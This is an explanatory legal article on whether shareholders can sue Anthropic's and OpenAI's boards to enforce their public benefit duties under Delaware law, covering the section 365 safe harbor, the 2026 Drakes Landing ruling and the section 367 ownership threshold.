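# Shareholder lawsuits to enforce public benefit duties at Anthropic and OpenAI

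## Public benefit corporations and the two AI companies that use the form

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose founding document names a public benefit and whose directors must weigh that benefit alongside profit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company behind ChatGPT, are both PBCs under the law of Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate.

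Directors are legally required to do this weighing, but very few people can enforce the duty. Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (2022), a law firm's guide for companies considering the form, explains that only shareholders may sue over it, and only if they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. A user, an employee or a member of the public harmed by an AI system may have other claims but cannot sue over this duty. Enforcing it on the public's behalf therefore depends on investors who are willing to go to court. The arrangement would be hardest to rely on if one of the two companies built something that gave it a lasting lead over everyone else, and its directors had to decide what to do with it.

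### Who decides what in a Delaware company

The founders of a Delaware company create it by filing a charter (formally the certificate of incorporation) with the state. The charter binds both directors and shareholders. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few major matters, such as mergers and changes to the charter, but they do not run the business and cannot give orders to the people who do. The directors, acting together as the board, have the power to run the business. In practice, the board delegates most of this power to officers, such as the chief executive, whom it hires and can fire.

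If a company's officers delay a new AI model and the board backs them, a shareholder who thinks the delay is foolish cannot vote on it. The shareholder can sell the stock, vote for different directors at the next election, or sue.

A shareholder who challenges a board's decision in court usually has to show that the directors breached a fiduciary duty, not just that the decision was unwise. A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of someone who manages something on behalf of others. Directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and deliberate properly before deciding. They also owe a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company and not for personal gain. Under the business judgment rule, as Wilson Sonsini describes it, a court will not interfere with most informed decisions by directors who have no personal stake in the outcome.

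Shareholder suits are either derivative or direct, depending on whether the company or the shareholder was injured. If directors sell the company's computer chips at half price to a firm that one of them owns, the company has lost the money, and the claim belongs to the company. The board controls the company's claims but is unlikely to sue its own members, so the law lets a shareholder sue in the company's name. This is a derivative suit, and any money the directors pay goes to the company rather than to the shareholder. If the board instead refuses to count a shareholder's votes, the shareholder is the one injured, and so sues directly and keeps whatever the court awards.

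Both kinds of case normally go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, where judges decide cases without a jury. The judges can award money, and they can also order a company to act or to stop. Without the power to give such orders, the court could do little about a powerful AI system except award damages afterwards.

### What the public benefit form changes

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider employees, customers or the wider public, but their decisions must ultimately serve the value of the shareholders' stock. When they sell control of the company, they must seek the best price available. Wilson Sonsini notes that until 2013 Delaware had no statute that let directors treat anyone else's interests as ends in themselves. Other states had passed laws permitting directors to consider such interests. Delaware went further in 2013 by creating a form of company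 whose directors must consider them.

Few established companies could use the public benefit corporation (PBC) form at first. Converting required approval from 90 percent of shareholders' voting power, and shareholders who dissented could ask a court to set a fair value for their stock. Delaware's legislature cut the required vote to two-thirds in 2015. In 2020 it lowered the requirement to a simple majority and abolished dissenters' right to a court valuation where the conversion was the only trigger. Veeva Systems, a software company, and United Therapeutics, a drug maker, then became the first two major public companies to convert. By January 2022, the law firm Wilson Sonsini counted 15 public PBCs and thousands of private ones. The firm also wrote that no case law addressed PBCs specifically. Delaware's first ruling on the duties of PBC directors came in July 2026.

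The governing text is short: eight sections of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. Section 361 makes a PBC subject to all of ordinary Delaware company law except where the subchapter adds to it or departs from it. A PBC therefore has the usual board, officers, votes and lawsuits, plus some extra obligations. (It is also a different thing from a "B Corp", which is a certificate that a private organization, B Lab, awards to companies that meet its standards.)

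Section 362 requires the charter to state in its heading that the company is a PBC and to identify one or more specific public benefits in its statement of purpose. It defines a public benefit very broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of negative effects, on people, entities, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. Its examples include artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to choose wording specific enough to guide decisions but not so narrow that it restricts the business. A company's lawyers will naturally favor broad wording, which makes it harder for a shareholder to accuse anyone of betraying the purpose. Changing the wording later requires approval from both the board and the shareholders.

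A public benefit corporation must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by its conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. None automatically outranks the others. Section 365 makes this balancing the directors' duty and protects them from liability for any informed, disinterested decision that is not plainly irrational.

The PBC form changes what a board may do less than one might think. Directors of an ordinary company could also hold back a dangerous product, by arguing that a disaster would ruin the business. Directors of a PBC can openly add that the product would hurt people, and that this counts even if selling it would have been profitable.

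Section 366 deals with information. At least every two years a PBC must give its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement has four parts:

- the objectives that the board has set
- the standards that the board has adopted to measure progress
- factual information, based on those standards, about how far the company has met the objectives
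- an assessment of its success

The board sets the objectives and also judges whether they were met. The company need not publish the statement or use an outside assessor unless its own charter or bylaws require this, and a board that sets itself vague objectives will probably report that it met them. A shareholder is therefore unlikely to find much evidence of a breach in the statement. Section 366 requires a statement only every two years, which is a long time in this industry. OpenAI Group became a PBC in October 2025, so section 366 alone would not require its first statement until October 2027.

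### Anthropic

Anthropic applied to the US securities regulator on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19 under the symbol ANT. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had closed, having sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for about $93.5 billion. It was the largest stock market debut in history. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion before falling back.

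Anthropic's charter commits the company to the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for the long-term benefit of humanity. This statement of its public benefit appears on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies must file before they sell shares to the public. On the same cover, Anthropic tells investors that it must balance this purpose against their financial interests and the interests of the people it affects, so investors who bought at $83 had been warned.

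Buyers got little say in how the business is run. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, generally elects a majority of the board, and a single share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. The ordinary public shares carry one vote each. Even if all their holders agreed that the board had gone badly wrong, they could still lose the vote, so the right to sue matters more to them than it would at a company where they could elect other directors.

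### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help pay for its research. On October 28, 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced its present arrangement, which OpenAI's *Our structure* describes. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation appoints every member of the Group's board and can replace them at any time.

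When the deal closed, the Foundation owned 26 percent of the Group, a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

Foundation and Group share one mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can.) OpenAI writes that a PBC "is required to advance its stated mission". That is slightly stronger than the Delaware Code, which requires directors to balance the mission against two other interests and sometimes allows them to put those interests ahead of it. OpenAI's charter is even stricter on questions of safety and security, where directors must consider only the mission.

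The Group's shares do not trade on any exchange. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI submitted preliminary documents for a listing in June 2026. Three months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes Altman as saying that the company must be free to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". At an ordinary company, a plaintiff's lawyer could use that statement against him, but the head of a PBC is expected to make some decisions of this kind. The delay also means that OpenAI's shareholders cannot yet use the $2 million threshold for suing, which applies only at listed companies.

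### Decisive capabilities

From here on, "decisive capability" means an AI capability that would give whoever directs it a lasting lead over rival companies or states. A lead in the rankings that lasts only until a competitor's next release does not count.

If an AI system could do AI research better than a company's own scientists, the company could run thousands of copies to design a better successor within weeks. The successor could then do the same, in a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, and a rival that started six months behind would fall further behind with each round. Nobody can be sure the lead would grow like this, since rivals might copy the method or steal the model, but the companies take the prospect seriously. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by a writer who follows the industry, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that recursive self-improvement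 is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it.

A board with such a system in its hands would have at least four options.

- Sell it, most likely as paid access. This probably brings in the most money soonest. It also lets customers use the capability, and some of them may be competitors or criminals.
- Withhold it until the company has better safeguards, or indefinitely. Shareholders lose income, and so does anyone whom the system would have helped.
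- Use it in-house, to build better models or to enter other industries. The company keeps its lead, while outsiders see very little of what it is doing.
- Give it to a government, whether by contract, as a gift or under pressure. How this looks to a shareholder will depend a great deal on the government and on the price.

Executives already discuss milder versions of withholding. Ma reports that OpenAI has talked about pausing as it reaches new levels of capability so that safety work can catch up, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that developers must improve their models more slowly.

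Neither company's stated purpose determines which of the four options a board should choose. One director could defend selling a research system as a way of spreading the benefits of AI to all of humanity, and another could defend locking it away in the same words. Shareholders could therefore challenge the decision from either side. A shareholder who believes the board is leaving a fortune or the cure for a disease unused would want a judge to make the company use what it has built, while one who believes the board is about to do something reckless would want a judge to stop it.

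The two questions are whether a shareholder suit can force a company to use a decisive capability and whether it can block its use. The answers may differ, because an order to stop would leave the company roughly where it was the day before, while an order to sell would require a judge to decide who the customers are, what they pay and which safeguards are good enough.

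## The duty to balance profit and public benefit, and how judges review it

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code requires directors to balance profit and public benefit, and section 365(b) makes it hard to prove that they failed to do so. Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery was the first judge to interpret these provisions in a written decision. The case, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), was a dispute over the rescue of a student-loan company.

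### What directors must weigh

Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of the people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. Because the first category covers only financial interests, a pension fund that bought Anthropic stock because it worries about AI has the same interest in that category as a hedge fund that wants the price to double. Directors can weigh the pension fund's worries only as concern for affected people or for the public benefit.

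The Code does not define "materially affected". At a student lender, the phrase plainly covers the students. At an AI company, it could cover users, workers whose jobs the models take over, people who live near the data centers and, if a system is dangerous enough, everyone alive. Many of these people want opposite things, and the directors have to decide among them. The public benefit includes only the benefit stated in the company's charter, so it is narrower than the public good.

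Section 365(a) does not set how much weight directors must give each interest. The law professor David Yosifon (2025) argues in *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation* that "balance" here means to ponder and rank, as a person weighs reasons, not to give each interest an equal share. Higher wages can mean higher prices for customers, and stricter environmental protection can mean both lower wages and higher prices. Directors choose the weights and may change them later. The law sets an ordinary company's goal and leaves the board to choose the means, whereas a PBC's board also has considerable say over the goal.

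Yosifon thinks this freedom could make PBCs bolder than ordinary companies. He gives the example of an AI developer whose charter commits it to protecting the environment. Its board might accept calamitous local damage from the power plants needed to train a model because it believes the model will do more for the environment later. Presumably the same reasoning would cover a board that rushed to build a dangerous system because it trusted itself more than its rivals. Yosifon rejects the suggestion that every PBC must at least try to avoid doing unreasonable harm to outsiders. That suggestion has some support in section 362, under which a PBC is intended "to operate in a responsible and sustainable manner", but the phrase comes with no test that a judge could apply.

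### The safe harbor for directors

Section 365(b) first provides that a director owes no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Directors must weigh these people's interests, but they owe duties only to the company and its shareholders.

The rest of section 365(b) is a safe harbor, meaning a rule that protects anyone who meets its conditions. It covers decisions that involve the balancing duty. A director "will be deemed to satisfy" every fiduciary duty to the company and its shareholders if the decision meets three conditions:

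- It is informed.
- It is disinterested, so the director has no personal stake that conflicts with the company's. (Under section 365(c), owning the company's own stock is not enough by itself to create a conflict.) A director of an AI company who also owned much of a cloud business would fail this condition when voting to give that business exclusive use of a new model.
- It is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

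A decision fails the last condition only if no sensible person would approve it, so it can pass even if most sensible people would not.

The wording of the safe harbor implies two limits, though no court has yet ruled on either. It protects a "decision", so it seems not to cover a board that never considered the question. It also protects "a director", so a plaintiff could argue that it does not cover an officer who releases a system without consulting the board.

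### Ordinary companies and the Revlon rule

The directors of an ordinary company may help people other than its shareholders only to raise the value of its stock, a duty that the Court of Chancery restated in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). They may raise wages to keep good engineers, for example, but not because the engineers deserve the money more than the shareholders do. In *A Strong First Step*, the legal scholar Michael Dorff (2025) concedes that this duty is very hard to enforce, because judges defer to nearly any business decision free of fraud and self-dealing. He adds that company lawyers still cite the duty to directors, and that companies often behave as if a court would enforce it.

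The rule is stricter when a board sells control of the company. During a takeover fight over Revlon, a cosmetics company, its directors favored one bidder and gave it an option to buy two important divisions for at least $100 million less than they were worth. In an opinion published in 1986, the Delaware Supreme Court held the option invalid because it had ended the bidding. The duty to seek the best price in a sale of control comes from that opinion, and it means directors may not accept less from a buyer who would treat the employees better.

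Delaware lawyers distinguish the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is how closely a judge checks whether they did it. There are three standards of review. Under the business judgment rule, a judge asks little more than whether a disinterested board was grossly negligent, which in Delaware company law means something close to reckless. Under enhanced scrutiny, the judge asks whether the directors had a reasonable aim and took reasonable steps toward it, but may not replace their reasonable choice with another. Under entire fairness, the strictest standard, the judge examines whether both the bargaining and the price were fair.

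Judges apply enhanced scrutiny to sales of control because the people running the sale have a lot at stake personally. Managers may want to keep their jobs, and advisers want their fees. Cook observed that Delaware decisions are unclear on whether *Revlon* imposes a duty to get the best price, gives judges a reason to examine the sale more closely, or both. The distinction seldom matters at an ordinary company, but it matters at a PBC because a duty to get the best price would leave directors no room to balance profit against public benefit.

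### The rescue of MPower

MPower Financing, PBC, lends to international students who want to study in the United States. By late 2024 it had lent more than $600 million and seemed to be heading for profit, but it was short of cash. Its agreements with lenders required it to hold at least $17 million on January 31, 2025, and it had tried and failed to raise money by selling stock.

Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, offered MPower $15 million in financing on January 20. They already held nearly $109 million of its debt and 25.5 percent of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of its directors. On January 30, one day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added a right to turn their debt into stock at $2.04 a share, which was later raised to $2.25. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in MPower's last funding round, in 2021. If the two firms used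 this right, they would own nearly 85 percent of the company, and everyone else's share would fall from 74.5 percent to about 15 percent.

The board approved the outline the next day without the votes of Tilden Park's two directors, and it did not agree to negotiate exclusively. It then handed the matter to a special committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian, which it told to seek the same amount of money on terms that would cost the other shareholders less. Potential investors got access to the company's records on March 6 and had until March 15 to make offers.

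One group of shareholders offered to raise $20 million, but Gordian turned the group away. Holders of more than half the stock wrote to the board to object and to demand a vote. The company's lawyer and chief executive had also recommended a vote, but one of Tilden Park's directors had opposed it, and the board never held one. The committee approved the deal on March 28. The two firms agreed to lend about $28 million. In return, they also got the right to appoint seven directors, a majority of the board, and to veto new stock, new debt, mergers, and the hiring and firing of managers.

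Eleven shareholders, who together owned nearly 30 percent of the common stock, sued in August 2025. They accused the committee's members of breaching their fiduciary duties and the two firms of helping them do so, and they asked for an injunction. Cook refused to fast-track the case. At the April 2026 hearing, the plaintiffs dropped their request for an injunction, leaving only the claims for the breach and for helping with it.

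### Why the shareholders lost

The defendants asked Cook to dismiss the case before either side presented evidence. At this stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they could support a valid claim. On July 29, 2026, Cook ruled that they could not and dismissed the case, barring the plaintiffs from filing it again.

By then, the plaintiffs had conceded that they had no facts to show gross negligence and that the committee's members were disinterested and independent. They also accepted that *Revlon* might need some modification at a PBC.

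Cook went further on *Revlon*, concluding that its duty to seek the highest price does not bind the directors of a PBC. He reasoned that directors who must pursue the highest price cannot also balance price against two other interests. He reached this conclusion even though nobody disputed that the deal transferred control and would have called for enhanced scrutiny at an ordinary company. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that his conclusion about *Revlon* does not bind later courts, because the result of the case did not depend on it.

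The result depended on the safe harbor. Cook put the burden on the plaintiffs to allege facts from which he could reasonably infer that the committee had not met one of the safe harbor's conditions. Since they had conceded that the committee was disinterested, they had to challenge how well informed it was or the decision itself.

Section 365 does not define "informed." Cook considered two tests. A judge could apply the business judgment rule and ask whether the directors were grossly negligent in gathering information, or apply enhanced scrutiny and ask whether their efforts were unreasonable. He did not choose between them because the plaintiffs failed under either. They had conceded that they could not show gross negligence. Under enhanced scrutiny, he reasoned, directors who must balance three interests have to inform themselves about all three, and the complaint concerned only the search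 for a better financial deal. Morrison Foerster found that the complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe MPower's type of company.

The plaintiffs did argue in a later brief that the committee had done no balancing. Cook rejected this argument as unsupported and too late, since a brief cannot add facts to a complaint. He also noted that the plaintiffs could have demanded the company's internal records before suing but had not.

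The remaining condition was sound judgment, which Cook read as a test for waste. Waste is an old and very narrow ground for attacking a board's decision, because it requires that the company received nothing in exchange for what it gave up. MPower had received money that it badly needed, and the plaintiffs had not alleged waste. The committee therefore kept its protection, and the claim against it failed. The claim that the two investment firms had helped the committee breach its duties also failed, because there was no breach.

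Cook added that he would almost certainly have dismissed the claim against the committee even without section 365(b). He would have relied on section 144, which protects deals that disinterested directors approve, and on MPower's charter, which shields directors from damages.

The court did not find that the committee had weighed the interests of MPower's students. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), MPower won because the plaintiffs never alleged a failure to balance, not because the record showed that anyone had balanced. A better-prepared plaintiff might at least get past the first stage. The opinion also does not discuss section 367, which sets the ownership threshold for suing. These plaintiffs held nearly 30 percent of the common stock, far more than the 2 percent they needed.

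### Closer review when control changes hands

Cook ruled out *Revlon* as a duty to get the best price. He wrote that it might still apply as a closer form of review, which he suggested calling "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, but he did not decide whether it does. Under that test, a judge might ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. Cook wrote in a footnote that these plaintiffs would almost certainly have lost under it anyway.

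Lawyers disagree about how significant this is. Morrison Foerster takes it as a clear sign that Delaware judges will review fundamental transactions by PBCs more closely. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026), by two lawyers at another firm, describes section 365(b) as in effect a business judgment rule written into statute. That rule protects informed and disinterested decisions unless they amount to waste. On this reading, closer review would seem to add little, because directors who qualify for the safe harbor have satisfied their duties and a judge has no reason to ask whether they balanced reasonably.

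A judge might still use closer review to decide whether the directors were informed, a question Cook raised and left unanswered. Closer review might also apply where the safe harbor has already failed, for instance because a director had a conflict of interest. Both are inferences from the structure of the opinion. Cook acknowledged that some would say closer review defeats the purpose of a safe harbor.

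In *M&A Under Delaware's Public Benefit Corporation Statute* (2014), Delaware lawyers Alexander, Hamermesh and two colleagues considered a similar problem. They imagined Praise Video, a PBC whose charter commits it to Mennonite religious values. One bidder offers $50 a share and would probably make combat games. Another offers $41 and would run the company as before. The board accepts the lower offer, which costs the shareholders about $9 million in total.

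Alexander and colleagues thought it nearly impossible for a court to second-guess that trade, because no judge can work out how many dollars a religious conviction is worth. But a judge could ask what the board had obtained for the $9 million. In the example, neither bidder would keep the public benefit in the company's charter, and the shareholders could only hope that the new chief executive would stay and keep his word. Alexander and colleagues suggested that a court might defer to the board on how to divide value between shareholders and the public, but check whether the board had acted reasonably to secure the most total value.

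The same approach would suit an AI company that turned down the highest bidder in favor of one it considered more careful. A judge can read the contract to see whether the buyer has promised to take any precautions, even though the judge cannot assign them a dollar value.

Judges apply enhanced scrutiny in only a few kinds of situation, including changes of control. Releasing or withholding a model is not a change of control, so a judge would normally review that decision under the business judgment rule. A financing deal, however, can transfer control. Control of MPower passed through a loan, a right to convert debt and an agreement about board seats, without a sale or merger. An AI company that needed money badly enough could sign a similar deal.

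### Whether the safe harbor also stops court orders

A shareholder who wanted to influence how a company used a decisive capability would ask for a court order rather than damages. *Drakes Landing* does not settle whether section 365(b) blocks court orders as well as damages, because the plaintiffs had dropped their request for an order. The better reading is that the section blocks both.

The main reason is the word "deemed". Under section 365(b), the directors are deemed to have satisfied their duties, so there is no breach. In his last footnote, Cook compared this wording with that of other Delaware rules that protect directors. A charter term that shields directors from damages does not remove the breach itself. Section 144 bars both orders and damages against the people it protects, but it too leaves open whether somebody breached a duty. The two investment firms also avoided liability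 because there was no breach for them to assist, although they were not directors and the safe harbor doesn't mention them. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, advises companies to consider this broader protection when they plan deals. Without a breach, it is also hard to see what a judge could order a board to stop.

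A shareholder could answer that section 365(a) is a command to the board as a body, while section 365(b) concerns each director's fiduciary duties. Perhaps a board can violate the command without any director breaching a duty, in which case a judge could halt the decision without finding any director at fault. Section 367 gives this argument some support because it covers "any action to enforce the balancing requirement", of whatever type, which suggests that the requirement could support a lawsuit by itself. And when Delaware's legislators wanted to rule out court orders in section 144, they said so explicitly, but they included no such language in section 365(b).

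These arguments have some merit but would probably fail. Cook treated the difference in wording between section 365(b) and section 144 as a reason to give section 365(b) more effect, and a shareholder would need a court to draw the opposite conclusion. Section 367 would still serve a purpose without a separate claim for violating section 365(a), because shareholders can still sue over decisions that were uninformed, conflicted or irrational. If shareholders could avoid the safe harbor just by asking for an order, judges would review the balancing that section 365(b) seems designed to leave to directors.

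Sales of control may be an exception. One of the earlier decisions quoted in Cook describes *Revlon* review as applying mainly outside claims for damages, which in practice means requests to stop a deal before it closes. If courts ever review PBCs more closely, they would most likely do so in response to such a request. This is again an inference, and it does not appear in Cook.

A shareholder has a much better chance of getting an order by showing that the safe harbor does not apply. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* describes a ruling in which the Court of Chancery barred Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, from reorganizing its stock to preserve its two founders' voting control. Cloudflare had used a special committee, as MPower had, but the court found that shareholders had a reasonable chance of proving that the committee acted to appease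 the founders rather than to advance the company's interests. MPower's shareholders probably gave up their best argument when they conceded that the company's committee was independent.

If a shareholder defeated the safe harbor, the judge would then have to decide how closely to review the board's decision, and the board might still win.

### How little weight the public benefit can receive

Suppose a board reads a ten-page memo on the risks of a new AI system, discusses it for a few minutes and then approves the most profitable plan. Every director understands the risks, but none gives them much weight. A court would very probably find that the board met its duty, because Section 365(a) sets no minimum weight for any of the three interests, the decision was informed and disinterested, and a very profitable plan is clearly not waste.

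Dorff expects courts to defer to a PBC's board under the business judgment rule, whether a shareholder complains that the company gives too little weight to profit or too much. An investor who wanted to force a cautious board to sell its best system would therefore be in no better position than one who wanted to restrain a greedy board.

Vague charters make neglect of the public benefit even harder to prove. Fisch and Solomon (2021) read the purpose statements of the most economically significant PBCs for *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* and found most too vague and aspirational to have legal effect.

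A board that never considered the public benefit faces more legal risk, because directors cannot balance an interest they have not considered. Cook expected directors to inform themselves about all three interests. He also thought it conceivable that directors who "utterly failed to attempt to" balance them had acted in bad faith, although section 365(c) may protect even those directors if they had no conflict of interest.

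One sentence in his opinion makes this less clear. He wrote that to show directors were uninformed, a plaintiff must allege facts suggesting that they did not reasonably inform themselves "as to the three interests". Morrison Foerster points out that a director might defend against such a claim by showing that he or she had considered any one of the three. On that reading, a board that studied the price in detail and ignored everything else would not count as uninformed.

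That seems to read too much into the sentence. The plaintiffs before Cook had complained only about price, and he faulted them for not alleging that the committee had ignored the other interests. He probably wouldn't have done so unless that allegation could have made a difference. No shareholder has yet gone to court with the opposite complaint, that the board studied the price but never asked who might be harmed.

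Boards can avoid the problem with little effort. Cooley, like Greco and Guarnera, advises directors to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests. A judge can tell from such minutes that a discussion took place, but not whether any director had an open mind. Dorff thinks the duty is still good for reinforcing a social purpose, though poor for enforcing one, because directors who sincerely want to serve the purpose have to stop and think about how each decision could harm other people.

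A board might knowingly expose the public to a terrible risk for money. If the last condition of the safe harbor excludes only waste, that decision is protected, because waste depends on what the company received and the company was well paid. But the wording of section 365(b) is broader. The test is whether any person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision, and few such people would approve the sale of a system likely to kill thousands. Cook took his reading from a case about an ordinary company, where the only issue was whether the company had received enough in exchange, and applied it to a loan, where it fitted well. In a case about a lethal product, a judge could return to the statute's wording and find that it covers more than a bad bargain. No court has yet done this, so a shareholder who relied on it would be asking for new law.

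## Who may sue, and who would want to

Section 367 of the Delaware Code requires shareholders to own a minimum amount of stock before they can sue a board for ignoring the public benefit, even if they have good evidence. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 cut that minimum from billions of dollars' worth to $2 million. Many investors can afford that, but few have much reason to pay for such a case.

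### The ownership threshold

Section 367 bars any lawsuit to enforce the balancing duty unless the plaintiffs own at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares. If the stock trades on a national securities exchange, they need 2 percent or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. The dollar test is therefore easier to meet at any listed company worth more than $100 million. The legislature set the $2 million figure in 2013 and has never adjusted it for inflation.

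Plaintiffs may add their holdings together. Two hundred people who each own $10,000 of Anthropic stock could sue as a group, but all of them would have to join the case, because section 367 counts the stock that "the plaintiffs in such action" own. A person with ten shares who offers to represent a million other small investors probably does not qualify. Section 367 counts shares, not votes, so an investor with non-voting stock can still sue.

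The plaintiffs must meet the threshold on the day they file. Section 367 does not specify which of that day's prices to use, so anyone who owns exactly $2 million of stock risks falling short. Anthropic's shares rose more than 9 percent in a few hours on December 3, 2026, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). They could fall as quickly, perhaps on news that the company was withholding its best product, just when an angry investor might want to sue. A fall in price after filing does not matter under section 367, although Delaware courts require derivative plaintiffs to keep some stock until the case ends.

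### The 2020 rewrite

Before 2020, the section allowed large shareholders to sue and did not expressly bar small ones from doing so. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019), shareholders above the same thresholds "may maintain a derivative lawsuit" to enforce the balancing duty. The text did not mention direct suits.

A company could argue from this that the law allowed only derivative suits by large shareholders. A small shareholder could argue that the threshold applied only to derivative suits, so anyone with a single share could sue directly.

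The present text rules out the small shareholder's argument, because it bars "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" by shareholders below the threshold. The rewrite may have helped large shareholders. The text now lists individual actions among those it regulates, which suggests that a shareholder above the threshold might have a direct claim as well as a derivative one. That shareholder would still have to show a personal injury, which is hard when the complaint is that the company released a dangerous product or failed to release a useful one.

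An ordinary Delaware company has no such threshold, so a shareholder with one share can bring a derivative suit against its directors. Directors of a PBC owe an extra duty that shareholders can enforce, but the threshold makes it harder to enforce than the ordinary duties.

### Stock bought too late

Section 367 leaves in place all the other conditions for a derivative suit and cites section 327 specifically. Section 327 requires the plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the challenged transaction, or to have received the stock later by operation of law, as an heir does. The rule stops people from buying stock to sue over something that has already happened.

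Suppose Anthropic's board decides in March to withhold a new model, a newspaper finds out in May, and a campaigner buys $2 million of stock in June. The campaigner satisfies section 367 but not section 327. She could argue that the board makes the decision again each day it withholds the model. A court would probably be reluctant to agree, since people who bought stock later could then challenge almost any decision.

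Section 327 requires a plaintiff to have been a shareholder when the decision was made but sets no minimum holding, while section 367 requires the full stake only on the filing date. On this wording, a campaigner could buy one Anthropic share now for about $120, wait until the board makes a decision they object to, and buy the rest before filing. Judges might dislike the tactic, but neither section seems to forbid it. Groups would have to be more careful, because a member who bought all their stock after the decision is not a proper derivative plaintiff, and the group might not be able to count that member's shares.

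Secrecy makes it more important for a potential plaintiff to have owned stock early. An AI company may use a powerful system internally for months before outsiders hear about it. Only people who already held stock during those months could bring a derivative suit over the decision to use it.

### The stake needed at Anthropic

The number of Anthropic shares that a plaintiff needs falls as the price rises.

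| Share price | Shares worth $2 million |
|---|---|
| $83.00 (offering price) | 24,097 |
| $111.50 (opening trade, November 19) | 17,938 |
| $118.855 (early trading, December 3) | 16,828 |

The share price in the last row comes from 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), a market note in a Chinese business newspaper, which also put Anthropic's market value at $1.57 trillion. Dividing the market value by the share price gives about 13.2 billion outstanding shares. Two percent of them is about 264 million shares, worth $31.4 billion, or 15,700 times what the dollar test requires.

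Other outlets report much higher values for the company. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) valued it at $1.5 trillion at the offering price, and ABC Bourse put it at nearly $2.2 trillion on December 3. Both figures imply about 18 billion shares. That count is probably "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those under employees' stock options. Section 367 refers to outstanding shares, so the lower count is the right one. The choice makes little practical difference, because 2 percent is worth tens of billions of dollars either way and nobody needs to own that much to sue any more.

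Until November 19, shareholders needed to own 2 percent of Anthropic to sue. When Anthropic raised money in May 2026, investors valued it at $965 billion, so 2 percent was worth about $19 billion. Only a handful of investors can have owned that much. Google and Amazon were probably among them. TIME reported in 2024 that each owned less than 15 percent.

### OpenAI with and without a listing

OpenAI's stock does not trade on an exchange, so its shareholders still need 2 percent to sue. The company's latest target for a private valuation was $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). No one has paid that price, but if it is about right, 2 percent is worth $25 billion. In October 2025, when OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26 percent stake at about $130 billion, 2 percent was worth about $10 billion.

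The Foundation and Microsoft, which held roughly 27 percent, were both far above the threshold at that time. New shares issued since then will have diluted both stakes, but not nearly enough to bring either below the threshold. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI, very probably qualifies too. Most current and former employees and remaining investors would have to pool their stock to qualify.

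OpenAI's two largest shareholders have little need to sue. The Foundation can replace the directors at any time. Microsoft is also a business partner and can press its views in private.

Listing on a stock exchange would reduce the stake required to sue from about $25 billion to $2 million. Long-serving employees and any moderately wealthy investor could then qualify on their own. It is a separate question whether the threshold also covers suits over the special safety clause in OpenAI's charter.

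### What a plaintiff would gain and pay

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, argued in 2024 that an AI company's promises about safety are credible only if outsiders have the power to enforce them and a strong incentive to do so. Section 367 now gives that power to anyone with $2 million of Anthropic stock, but it doesn't add any incentive to use it.

If a derivative suit made Anthropic 1 percent more valuable, shareholders would gain $15.7 billion in total, but a plaintiff with $2 million of stock would gain only $20,000. Legal fees in a case of this size could easily run to millions of dollars. Almost all of the gain would go to the other shareholders, who did nothing. This free-riding encourages every shareholder to wait for someone else to sue.

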